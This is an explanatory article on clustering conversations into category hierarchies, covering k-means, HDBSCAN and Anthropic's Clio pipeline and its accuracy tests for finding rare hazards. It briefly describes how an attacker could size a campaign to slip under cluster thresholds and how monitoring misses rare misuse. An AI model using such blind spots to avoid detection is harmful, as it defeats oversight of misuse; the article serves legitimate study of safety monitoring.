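# How language models turn clusters of conversations into hierarchies of categories

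## How texts are grouped, named and arranged in a hierarchy

Text clustering means grouping documents by similarity without defining the groups in advance. Developers of AI assistants apply it to users' conversations with the assistants and to red-team attacks, which are prompts or conversations that testers write to make a model misbehave. Both collections have become too large for people to read. In newer systems, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) names the groups, helps arrange them in a hierarchy, and in some designs also creates the groups.

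Suppose a safety team wants to know which hazards appear in 100,000 conversations, especially any not yet on its list. A hazard here is any kind of harmful use or behaviour that belongs on that list. One person reading a conversation a minute, forty hours a week, would need about ten months to read them all. Computing cost is a minor obstacle. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of running Anthropic's clustering system over 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

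A team that already had a complete list of categories would not need clustering. It could label a few thousand conversations by hand, train a classifier on them and count the results. A classifier can only assign labels from the list it was given. If those labels are fraud, self-harm and weapons, it will file a request for help with spying on a partner under one of the three or under none, but never under a new category such as "covert surveillance". Discovery is the step that produces a category nobody had listed. According to the information-retrieval textbook on the Stanford NLP Group's website, clustering differs from classification in having no labelled training set to show which documents belong together. Many systems perform discovery and classification one after the other, so it is easy to mistake the classification for discovery.

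### Texts as points in space

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network trained on a large number of pairs of related texts produces the embeddings and places texts with similar meanings close together. Clio's embedding model turns each text into 768 numbers, none of which can be interpreted on its own.

The distance between two embeddings a and b is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², computed over 768 coordinates instead of two. Some systems use the cosine of the angle θ between the embeddings instead. If every embedding has length 1, both measures rank pairs of texts in the same order, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ. Utrecht University's teaching slides *Data-analysis and Retrieval Clustering* call the two measures "almost equivalent" for clustering. The equivalence is not exact because the average of several length-1 embeddings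 does not itself have length 1.

How close two conversations are depends on what text was embedded. Clio embeds a short summary of each conversation, so a hazard that the summary leaves out doesn't affect the conversation's position. Tamkin and colleagues note that the question used to produce the summary also affects which conversations end up close together. If the summary describes the topic, a conversation about a courteous phishing email lands near others about phishing emails, but if it describes the user's manner, the same conversation may land near one about a courteous cover letter.

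### K-means, worked through on six texts

K-means splits points into k groups, each centered on the average of its points, and the user chooses k. The six requests below and their positions are invented, and the positions have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Request | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a text message that looks like it came from a bank | (1, 1) |
| B | Draft an email that gets staff to send me their passwords | (2, 3) |
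| C | Make this fake invoice look real | (3, 2) |
| D | Fix the grammar in my cover letter | (8, 1) |
| E | Shorten my thesis abstract | (9, 1) |
| F | How can I read my girlfriend's messages without her noticing? | (4, 10) |

The algorithm picks k texts at random as starting centres, or seeds. It assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats those two steps until nothing changes. For example, with k = 2, the algorithm might pick A and C as seeds.

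In the first round, B, D, E and F are all nearer to C than to A, so A is alone in its cluster, and the centre of the other five texts moves to their average, (5.2, 3.4). In the second round, B and C are closer to A than to that centre, so they join A's cluster. The centres move to (2, 2) and (7, 4). In the third round no text changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. The three scams are together, and F, the request to spy on a girlfriend, is in a cluster with a cover letter and a thesis abstract. F is 6.7 from that cluster's centre and 8.2 from the other one. K-means assigns every text to a cluster, so F is put in the nearer one even though it belongs in neither.

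The procedure always stops, because neither step can raise the total squared distance of texts from their centres (the textbook's "residual sum of squares") and there are only finitely many ways to group the texts. But it may stop before reaching the lowest possible total. The total in the example above is 72, whereas starting from A and D puts F with the scams and gives a total of 55.5. Starting from C and F leaves F alone in one cluster and the other five texts in the other, for a total of 56.4. According to the textbook, an outlier chosen as a seed often ends up alone in a cluster like this, even though a grouping with a lower total probably exists. The textbook's remedies include excluding outliers when choosing seeds, or running the algorithm several times and keeping the grouping with the lowest total.

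Following that advice here means choosing the grouping with 55.5, which hides the spying request among the scams. The advice is sound for summarising a collection, but the quantity that k-means minimises is lower when groups are compact, and a rare hazard contributes almost nothing to it.

A larger k would help. The best totals for one to six clusters are 115.5, 55.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The total keeps falling until every text has its own cluster, so picking the k with the lowest total doesn't work. The usual heuristic is to look for the "knee", where the total stops falling quickly. For these six texts the knee is clearly at three clusters, where F first has a cluster to itself. The knee is less clear in real collections. The Stanford NLP Group's example uses 1,203 news stories from four categories, and its curve flattens twice, at four clusters and again at nine. The textbook concludes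 that there is "seldom a single best number of clusters" and that the choice has to depend on something outside the data. The choice of k also roughly limits what a safety team can see. A thousand clusters over 100,000 conversations average a hundred conversations each, so a hazard that appears in only eight conversations will usually share a cluster with unrelated ones.

### Clustering by density, and the points left over

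HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering) doesn't require every point to belong to a cluster. *How HDBSCAN Works*, in the hdbscan documentation, compares clusters to dense islands in a sparse sea. The algorithm measures how crowded the area around each point is by the distance to its kth nearest neighbour (a different k from the one above). It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two kth-neighbour distances. This leaves distances within dense regions roughly unchanged and moves isolated points further from the rest.

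Next the algorithm links the points, then gradually lowers a threshold and cuts every link longer than it, which splits the collection in stages. If a cluster breaks into two pieces that both reach a minimum size set by the user, the algorithm treats them as separate clusters. If one piece is too small, the algorithm removes its points and the cluster continues without them. Finally, the algorithm keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of thresholds and labels every other point −1, for noise.

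This example applies the method to the six requests, with a minimum cluster size of two and one neighbour as the measure of crowding. F drops out first, when the threshold falls below 7.3, its distance from B. At 5.1, the remaining five split into scams and editing. F ends with the label −1, which is accurate in this case. With a minimum size of three, the two editing requests are too few to form a cluster, so there is no split.

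The label "noise" can mislead. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to brain recordings, cautions that the label does not mean the recording was noisy in the electrical sense. Likewise, a conversation labelled −1 need not be gibberish, and someone looking for unlisted hazards might well start with such conversations. However, *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) notes that HDBSCAN may label a substantial number of points as noise, and it assigns each of them to the cluster of its nearest neighbours. If we did this here with a single neighbour, F would join the scams because its nearest neighbour is B. The output would then no longer show which texts no category describes, and nobody would have read them.

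Anthropic nevertheless uses k-means for Clio. Tamkin and colleagues report that it works "surprisingly well" on what they regard as a continuous spread of conversation types, with no clean gaps between them. If there are no such gaps, an algorithm that looks for well-separated clusters has few to find. To tell separate clusters from a single continuum with a shrinking core, one could do as *Clustering without clusters* does and run HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the points, recording the number of clusters and the share of points labelled as noise at each setting.

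### From word lists to written names

Once texts are grouped, each group needs a name. Topic models, which were popular before language models were used for naming, described a group by its most probable words. The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. For example, a topic might be listed as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and the reader has to name it.

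Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether such lists make sense to people. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers then saw a topic's five most probable words shuffled with a sixth word from elsewhere, and had to pick the intruder. They found it easily in the art topic. Another topic contained "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and 87.5% of the workers picked "taxis", which the model itself had put in the topic. The type of model that was generally best at predicting unseen text did worst with the human judges. Across the experiment, better prediction tended to go with less readable topics, including in the finer-grained models.

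People still use the study's title to criticize clustering, as Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) do in *TnT-LLM*. The study itself is less critical. It found many coherent topics and supported using them to explore a collection.

When a language model names such a group "Legislative proposals", the reader doesn't have to work out the topic from a list of words. But the name may hide the fact that the group also includes taxis, because a fluent name describes the majority of a cluster and gives no hint of what else is inside. The word list at least showed the misfit, so it is more useful than the name if the main risk is overlooking items that don't belong.

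### Three orders of work

Clio groups the texts by running k-means on their embeddings. A language model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a description. Nobody has to guess in advance what the collection contains, but the distances between embeddings determine the groups before any language model compares one conversation with another.

TnT-LLM, from Microsoft, writes the categories before sorting the texts, and never clusters embeddings. A language model reads summaries of a sample of texts, batch by batch, to draft and revise a taxonomy, which is a set of named and described categories. A model then assigns texts to those categories. Wan and colleagues describe clustering as an approach that "flips" the traditional order of writing a taxonomy first and labelling texts second. Their method in a sense restores that order, with a language model replacing the expert.

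The remaining order is to propose many categories, sort the texts into them, and keep the best subset of categories. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) does this with a method called GoalEx. Given a goal in plain words, one language model proposes 30 to 50 candidate categories, another checks every text against every candidate, and an optimiser picks a fixed number of candidates that together cover most texts with little overlap. Here too, the categories are written as sentences before any text is assigned to them.

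Each method handles the spying request, F, differently. K-means has to put F in some cluster, so coverage, the share of texts that at least one category describes, is 100% "by design", as Wan and colleagues point out, even if F's category is called "Edit documents". TnT-LLM has an "Other" label. If its sample contained nothing like F, the taxonomy has no category for F, but F may be labelled "Other", where a person can find it. In GoalEx, F gets a category only if a model proposes a suitable one and the optimiser keeps it, and the optimiser has to choose between a category that covers one text and categories that cover hundreds.

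The methods also differ in where discovery ends and classification begins. In TnT-LLM, discovery ends once the taxonomy is final, and the sorting that follows is classification, however novel the categories. In Clio, k-means may isolate a new hazard, but the team learns of it only if the cluster's written name is specific enough to reveal it. In all three methods, the language model probably favours names it saw in training, because its training data includes many texts about phishing but none about a hazard that has not been named. None of these tests settles whether it does.

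### Merging upward or splitting downward

A thousand named clusters are still a lot to read, so a hierarchy groups them under broader parent categories. The clusters at the bottom, which are made directly from texts, are called base clusters.

The classical way to build a hierarchy from the bottom up is to start with each text in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. If the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members, D and E merge first, then B and C, then A joins B and C, then the scams and editing groups merge, and F joins last. According to the Stanford NLP Group's textbook, the drawbacks are that the work grows at least with the square of the number of texts and that merges based on local patterns "cannot be undone". A collection of 100,000 texts has about five billion pairs, while one round of k-means with a thousand centres needs 100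 million distances.

Splitting works from the top down. It divides the whole collection with a fast method such as k-means, then divides each part. For a fixed number of levels, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of texts, and the first splits take the entire collection into account. Some evidence suggests that splitting gives more accurate hierarchies in some circumstances. The Stanford NLP Group reports no consensus on whether hierarchical methods produce better clusters than flat ones.

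Clio builds its hierarchy from the bottom up, starting with named clusters instead of single texts to keep the number of items manageable. A language model chooses each cluster's parent. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and classical merging for this step and judged the results inferior. TnT-LLM can work from the top down, writing a new taxonomy for the texts inside each category. Wang and colleagues apply GoalEx repeatedly to get finer clusters.

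The direction in which a hierarchy is built can affect whether a rare hazard gets its own category. Building upward can only group the existing base clusters, so eight spying requests scattered among clusters about scams and phone repairs stay scattered at every higher level. Splitting downward gives more chances to find them, since eight texts that go unnoticed among 100,000 may stand out among 200. This works only if the top-level sorting puts all eight in the same branch. If three go to "Relationship advice" and five to "Phones and software", there may be too few in each branch to form a category.

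## Clio: how Anthropic's pipeline builds a hierarchy of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people do with its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. The company renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, as Anthropic (2026) mentions in a post about opening it to outside researchers. The method is still largely the one Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024.

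Their paper illustrates it with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that researchers gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one, the user pasted a question that asked which of several things was not an issue between the Colonists and England and ended with "(1 Point)". Clio turned this conversation into the following texts.

| Stage | Text |
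|---|---|
| Conversation | A quiz question about the Colonists and England, ending "(1 Point)" |
| Summary | A request to answer "multiple-choice questions about historical events" concerning the colonies and England |
| Base cluster | "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics" |
| Middle category | "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects" |
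| Top category | "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development" |

None of these is wrong, but the summary omits "(1 Point)", which suggests that the question came from a graded test. A safety team interested in cheating would want to know that. The base cluster puts students who want answers in the same category as teachers who want questions.

### From conversation to summary

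Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Analysts can sample conversations directly, which gives each one equal weight, or sample Claude's replies and keep one per conversation, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. They can also filter the sample before clustering by having Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics, and keeping only those with a "yes". Like splitting a collection, filtering gives a rare kind of request a better chance of forming its own cluster, but analysts have to know which subject to filter for.

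Next, Clio extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For each facet that requires reading, Claude 3 Haiku answers the same question about every conversation. For example, it identifies the main languages and rates how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. The summary in the table is its answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

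The instructions limit each summary to two sentences and forbid personal information and proper nouns, although this one contains "England". The model is also told to be specific about harmful content (the example given is a request for help making anthrax) and to "assume neither good nor bad faith".

Clio embeds the answer to one open-ended question about each conversation. The other facets don't affect which conversations are clustered together, but analysts can later look up, for example, the mix of languages in each cluster.

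### Why the question decides what counts as similar

The quiz summary adequately answers the question given to the model, since the user did want an answer to a multiple-choice question about history. The question doesn't cover where the request came from or why the user needed the answer, and a model instructed to assume neither good nor bad faith has little reason to speculate. The embedding therefore reflects the subject and the format but not the test.

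As with the courteous phishing email, a different question would have put the conversation elsewhere. A question about the setting of the request might have placed it near graded tests in chemistry and law, and a cluster about cheating could have formed.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises outside researchers against asking what is wrong with each conversation. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even if the conversation doesn't support it. In Anthropic's made-up example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and concludes that one user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, if a question asks for a problem and doesn't allow the answer "no issues", Claude will report problems even where there are none, and the resulting clusters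 will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them.

Someone looking for unlisted hazards will miss clues like "(1 Point)" if they ask Claude neutral questions, but questions that imply suspicion lead it to report clues that aren't there. Letting Claude answer "nothing notable" helps prevent these false reports, but only if Claude recognises what is notable, which is hardest for a hazard that nobody has described.

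Badly worded questions are also hard to detect, because in research runs nobody reads the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks. In spring 2026, the company let a Stanford group, an Oxford group, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each write questions for about 250,000 conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The company withheld one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led to misleading descriptions.

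### Base clusters and the secret value of k

Clio embeds the summaries with all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available model, and k-means sorts them into base clusters. Here k can run to many thousands.

Tamkin and colleagues publish their prompts, the names of their models and most of their settings, but not k. They adjust k to the number of conversations, and explain that the exact values could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would be too little to form its own cluster. For example, an attacker who knew that clusters averaged 100 conversations might limit a spam campaign to 30 and expect it to be grouped into a larger cluster about marketing.

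The protection is modest. K-means has no minimum cluster size, so 30 nearly identical requests that are far from everything else may get their own cluster even when clusters average 100. The attacker would also need to know what fraction of all conversations Anthropic samples. If Anthropic samples one in ten, a campaign of 300 conversations contributes only about 30.

Anthropic is more open about the research data it published in 2026. Its privacy risk analysis assumes that an adversary knows how the clustering works, how many conversations were drawn for the study and what its questions were, and Anthropic writes that it does not treat "any part of the method or a study's configuration as secret". Anyone can count the clusters in the published data, which gives a lower bound on k, since removing or merging small clusters only reduces their number. This may not reveal much about the search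 for misuse, because according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work, and k can differ there.

### Naming a base cluster

To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to the cluster's centre. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Both should fit the summaries inside the cluster and distinguish them from those outside.

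The outside summaries keep names from being too general. A model that read only 50 history questions might write "Answer multiple-choice questions", which would fit the neighbouring clusters just as well. The quiz cluster's parent category covers "various subjects", so there were evidently other clusters of quiz questions, and "historical and political topics" distinguishes this one from them.

Specific names also matter for safety, because an analyst who scans a thousand names can do little with a vague one. The prompt gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a better kind of name than "Write erotic content", and it instructs the model not to hesitate to describe harmful or sensitive topics.

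However, the name should also reflect "most of the statements" rather than one or two. Suppose that eight requests to read a partner's messages share a cluster with 92 ordinary questions about phones. The model reads 50 summaries, which on average will include four of the eight requests. The chance that they include none is only about 0.3%, but if the model follows the instructions, it will still leave the requests out of the name. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, a sample of 50 would miss all eight about two times in three, and then no change to the wording of the prompt could help.

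Sometimes the instruction about harm has more influence on the name. Anthropic cautions that names tend to emphasise a cluster's most concerning conversations, and so sound more severe than the typical conversation in it. For instance, ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user may become "uncritical sycophancy". The company describes this as favouring recall over precision, meaning that the tool catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. This is sensible in a search for hazards, since an analyst can investigate and dismiss an alarming name but has no reason to investigate a bland one, but it makes the names a poor basis for claims about how common a harm is.

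### Building the levels above

Clio gives each base cluster a name and description, then builds the rest of the hierarchy from these without going back to the conversations or their summaries.

It first sets a target for the number of categories at each level. If there are n_base base clusters, n_top top categories and L levels in total, the ratio between one level and the level below it is

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)).

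For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio of each level's size to the one below it is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 categories. With four levels, the ratio is about 0.215, and the levels have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10 categories. Because the ratio is constant, a reader who opens a category finds roughly the same number of subcategories at every level, about ten in the three-level case.

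The prompts let Claude create 0.5 to 1.5 times the target number of categories, which means 50 to 150 at the middle level. The paper's description of the algorithm instead gives the range as n_l ± 1.5 n_l, which is presumably a mistake because it would allow a negative number of categories.

To create the middle level, Clio embeds the name and description of each base cluster and runs k-means on these embeddings. This groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of 40 on average, so 1,000 clusters form 25 neighbourhoods. Clio uses the neighbourhoods only to split the names and descriptions into batches for Claude, since the full set may not fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

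Claude proposes parent categories for each neighbourhood. With 100 categories to divide among 25 neighbourhoods, it proposes about four for each. Claude also reads the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood. Without them, a theme that spans two neighbourhoods might get two parents, or none if each neighbourhood had too few examples for Claude to propose one.

Different neighbourhoods will still produce similar proposals, so Claude reads the combined list of proposed names and merges those with nearly the same meaning until about 100 are left. Anthropic instructs Claude not to just keep the vaguest name in each group. In the prompts for both proposing and merging names, Anthropic also states that clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred".

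Claude then assigns the base clusters to parent categories one at a time. It reads the cluster's name and description and the full list of parents, then picks the best fit. Clio shuffles the list to keep the order from biasing the choice. Since the list contains the parents from all neighbourhoods, a cluster that k-means put in an unsuitable batch can still get a suitable parent. Claude has no "none of these" option, so the upper levels leave no cluster unassigned either, and a cluster about something entirely new goes under the closest parent even if the fit is poor.

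The clusters assigned to a parent may differ from those its name was based on, so Claude writes a new name and description for each parent once the assignments are complete. Clio then repeats the procedure on the 100 middle categories to get about ten top ones.

The renaming step probably explains why the upper levels are so vague. A base cluster's name only has to reflect most of its summaries, but the prompt for naming a parent category asks for a name that is "reflective of all of the clusters" in it. A top category contains 100 base clusters on average, and few specific phrases of ten words or fewer describe all of them. In the WildChat examples, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" contains both a question about metaphysics and one about GPU use when training a language model. Another conversation, about adding a character to Minecraft, is in a base cluster and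 a top category with the same name, "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design", although the category between them has a different name that also covers gameplay.

Claude names the top-level categories from the names of lower categories, which it named from the names of clusters. If it leaves a hazard out of a base cluster's name, that hazard cannot reappear at higher levels. Even a hazard included in a base cluster's name may be hard to find from the higher levels unless Claude also made it a parent category, which the slight preference for harmful categories makes more likely.

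Tamkin and colleagues judged that HDBSCAN and classical (agglomerative) merging built worse hierarchies than Claude, but they give no figures. Those methods may have done worse because they rely entirely on distances between embeddings. "Answer history quizzes" and "Write history quizzes" are close in subject and wording, and an algorithm that measures only distance can't take into account that a safety team would want them apart. Claude didn't separate answering from creating in the WildChat example either, but a team could ask for that distinction in the part of Clio's prompts that holds extra naming requirements for each facet.

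### The tree and the map

Analysts can browse the finished hierarchy as a tree or a map. The tree lists the top categories, which open to show the categories and clusters inside them, with their descriptions. The map spreads the clusters over a plane and shows finer ones as the analyst zooms in. The UMAP algorithm calculates the positions by reducing each conversation's embedding from 768 numbers to two while trying to keep similar conversations near each other. The map is not used to form the clusters, and distances on it are only a rough guide to distances between the original embeddings.

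Analysts can use the other facets in both views. A sidebar shows how a selected cluster breaks down by language or length and how that breakdown has changed over time, and analysts can colour the whole map by any facet. Anthropic's June report on Claude's economic use (Anthropic, 2026) similarly plots clusters of requests by time of day. Requests for media recommendations are most concentrated in the evening, and those for sleep advice in the last few hours before dawn.

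Anthropic has also published a real hierarchy, built from conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the data files of *EconomicIndex* (2025). According to the accompanying documentation, *Cluster Level Data* (2025), the hierarchy has names and descriptions at three levels and gives the approximate share of conversations and users for each base cluster. It also includes facet-based figures, such as how often people used the model's "Thinking" feature.

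The concern score is probably the most useful facet for a safety team. Sorting the base clusters by their average score avoids the vague upper levels and may draw attention to a cluster with an unremarkable name. The average works less well for mixed clusters. If the eight spying requests each score 4 and the 92 questions about phones each score 1, the average is 1.24. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with scores below 1.75 out of one of their charts to keep it readable, which would have excluded this cluster. Sorting by the highest score in each cluster, or by the number of conversations that score 4 or more, would bring it to the top.

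When a cluster looks suspicious, authorised staff can open representative conversations from it. This is the only point in the process where a person might see "(1 Point)".

### What a run costs

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81 at Anthropic's 2024 prices. This assumes 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) per conversation, 100 tokens per summary, and 1,000 base clusters of 100 conversations each. Of that total, writing the summaries costs $45.00, naming the base clusters $3.75, and building the hierarchy $0.06.

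The last two figures look too low. If Claude reads 100 summaries of 100 tokens for each of 1,000 clusters, it reads 10 million tokens, but the estimate includes only one million. The other nine million tokens add $27. For the hierarchy, the estimate includes 18,000 input tokens, but if Claude assigns 1,000 clusters one at a time from a list of 100 parents, it reads 100,000 category names. Even with both corrections, the total would probably stay below $100.

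Summaries account for more than half of the cost in either calculation, so repeating only the later steps costs less than half as much as a full run. Claude has to read all the conversations again to answer a new question about them, but a new value of k requires only new names and a new hierarchy, because the summaries and their embeddings already exist. A team could therefore cluster the same summaries at several values of k and look for small clusters that appear only at the larger values.

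Clio's cost estimate is based on the older Claude 3 Haiku, and current prices are different. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) says that the company's newest small model, which it recommends for summaries and classification, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. That figure doesn't convert Clio's estimate directly, because it isn't a comparison with Claude 3 Haiku.

### What has changed since 2024

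The core of the method has not changed. The appendix Anthropic published in August 2026 describes the same sequence of written questions, summaries, embeddings, k-means and names, and describes the prompts as "substantially the same" as those in the 2024 paper. Tamkin and colleagues said when they announced Clio that they planned to keep moving it to the latest Claude models, but the appendix refers only to "Claude", without a version.

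It does describe some behaviour that the original paper did not state explicitly. For example, Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to meet its privacy thresholds, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. A strange mixture in the published data may therefore come from the merging rather than from k-means.

Each conversation also belongs to just one cluster. Anthropic estimates that as of May 2026 about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, covered more than one topic. If someone asks for help with a cover letter and then asks how to interpret a partner's messages, both requests have to fit into one summary and one cluster.

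Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because k-means usually starts from random positions and Claude's wording varies between runs. Anthropic treats this as a reason not to read much into a cluster's exact size. A hazard that appears in only a few conversations may also get its own cluster in one run but not in another, so the lack of a cluster in a single run is weak evidence that the hazard is absent from the data.

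To measure how common something is, Anthropic now recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and then using clusters to see what each category contains. It took measurements of this sort for its election work in autumn 2026. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the tool on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, which k-means would be unlikely to separate from the rest. Anthropic could look for them because its rules already described them.

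A team at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the 2026 research data and failed, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases and to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". Together, these changes would make the research version less likely to show a hazard that only a few people have discovered, or to describe it in the words those people use.

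## Clio: how accurate its clusters are

Anthropic tested Clio by having reviewers check samples of its summaries, clusters and parent categories by hand, and by running it on invented conversations whose topics were known in advance. Most of the results Tamkin and colleagues report are above 90%. The best-known figure, 94%, comes from a test in which Anthropic gave Clio the correct top categories, so it is poor evidence that Clio can find a category nobody has listed.

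### Checking each stage by hand

The reviewers looked at random conversations from Claude.ai and at conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

| What reviewers judged | Sample | Random | Flagged | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy of base cluster titles | 183 clusters, 5,904 assignments | 99% | 96% | 97% |
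| Accuracy of higher-level titles | 183 clusters, 1,094 assignments | 95% | 99% | 97% |

When Claude's summaries were wrong, they usually left out some of the requests in long conversations with several topics. Claude typically kept any harmful requests, which may be why the summaries of the 100 flagged conversations had only two errors, compared with seven for the other 100. A difference this small could be due to chance. Leaving out harmless requests matters less to a safety team, provided Claude recognises which requests are harmful.

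An accurate summary can also omit the detail that matters. A reviewer would probably have judged Clio's summary of the history quiz accurate, even though it leaves out "(1 Point)".

The reviewers also rated how concerning each of the 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings and Claude's had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order. Anthropic chose this measure because Anthropic uses the scores for comparison. If Claude rated most conversations one point too low, the correlation would barely change, but a team that counted conversations scoring 4 or more would miss many that should have scored 4. A high correlation is also easier to get when half the sample is flagged than in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless.

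New facets need their own accuracy checks. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford group tested its questions. For each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations and compared their labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The researchers then reworded the questions until all the labels matched on the same ten conversations.

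That 100% doesn't estimate how Claude would do on new conversations, because the researchers had fitted the wording to those ten. The sample is also so small that a model with 75% accuracy would label all ten correctly about 6% of the time. The 56% is more informative, since it is roughly what a team would get by using its first draft without checking it.

### Misplaced conversations and vague titles

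In the review of base clusters, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a request to analyse a stock might be placed in "analyze business case studies" although it did not involve a case study.

An error rate of 3% is low enough for a general picture of what people do with Claude. But in a collection of 100,000 conversations, about 3,000 would be misplaced, and if a hazard appears in only eight conversations, all eight could be among them.

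The reviewers also measured only precision, by looking within a cluster for conversations that didn't belong. To measure recall, they would have had to search all the other clusters for conversations that did belong. If eight spying requests were scattered over clusters about phones and relationships, each would seem to fit its cluster, and reviewers using this method would find nothing wrong.

When reviewers rejected a flagged cluster's title, it was most often because the title was too generic about the type of harm. This seems to be rare, since 96% of the 83 flagged clusters had accurate titles, which leaves only about three that did not. But it is a serious fault in a search for hazards. The reviewers could recognise an overly generic title because they had read the cluster's contents, whereas an analyst who sees only the titles has nothing to compare them with.

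At the higher levels, 97% of titles accurately described their contents. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a title as broad as "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" is hard to get wrong. The 97% also covers only the titles, and Tamkin and colleagues don't separately report how many of the 1,094 assignments were wrong.

### Invented conversations with known topics

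Checking each stage separately can miss errors that build up from one stage to the next. To test several stages together, Anthropic needed conversations with known topics, so it had Claude write them.

Staff first wrote a list of broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". A "helpful-only" version of Claude, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, divided each category into narrower ones, such as questions comparing the S&P 500 with other indexes. Claude then wrote several opening prompts for each narrow category, varying their length, tone and language at random, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user.

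Anthropic made 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 broad categories this way, and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, such as "inquiries about illegal drug manufacturing". The conversations were in 15 languages.

Clio summarised the conversations and grouped them into base clusters as usual. Anthropic then gave Claude the original 20 or 18 categories, instead of having it propose parent categories as it normally would. Claude assigned each base cluster to the category that fit best. A conversation counted as correct if it ended up in the category it was written for.

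Clio categorized 94% of the ordinary conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and 84% of the concerning ones. It made about 1,200 errors on the ordinary conversations and 3,100 on the concerning ones.

Anthropic gives three explanations for the gap. Claude tends to be evasive about harmful text, which makes Clio less accurate. The same evasiveness probably lowered the quality of the invented conversations. Some of the concerning categories also overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, so a conversation about a secret cancer cure could reasonably fit either.

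Only the first explanation is a fault in Clio, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much each one contributes. In the manual review, 98% of the summaries of real flagged conversations were accurate, which is some evidence that evasive summaries are not the main cause. But the invented conversations may have been more extreme than the real ones, and Claude could also have given the clusters evasive names.

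Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. This is probably because Claude writes every summary in English, so the embedding model never has to handle Georgian. These figures cover only the ordinary conversations, so they don't show whether Clio handles harmful requests equally well in every language.

### Why the 94% doesn't measure discovery

To score well on this test, Clio had to keep different topics in separate base clusters, give those clusters informative names, and match the names to a list it was given.

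If the eight spying requests form their own base cluster and "covert surveillance" is one of the supplied categories, Claude only has to match "Read a partner's messages secretly" to it, which is easy. In a real search for unlisted hazards, that category would not be supplied, so Claude would have to create it from one small cluster among a thousand.

The test also had no rare categories. The 20 ordinary categories averaged about 970 conversations each, or 5% of the set. A category of eight conversations would be 0.04% of the set, so Clio could miss all eight and still score 94%.

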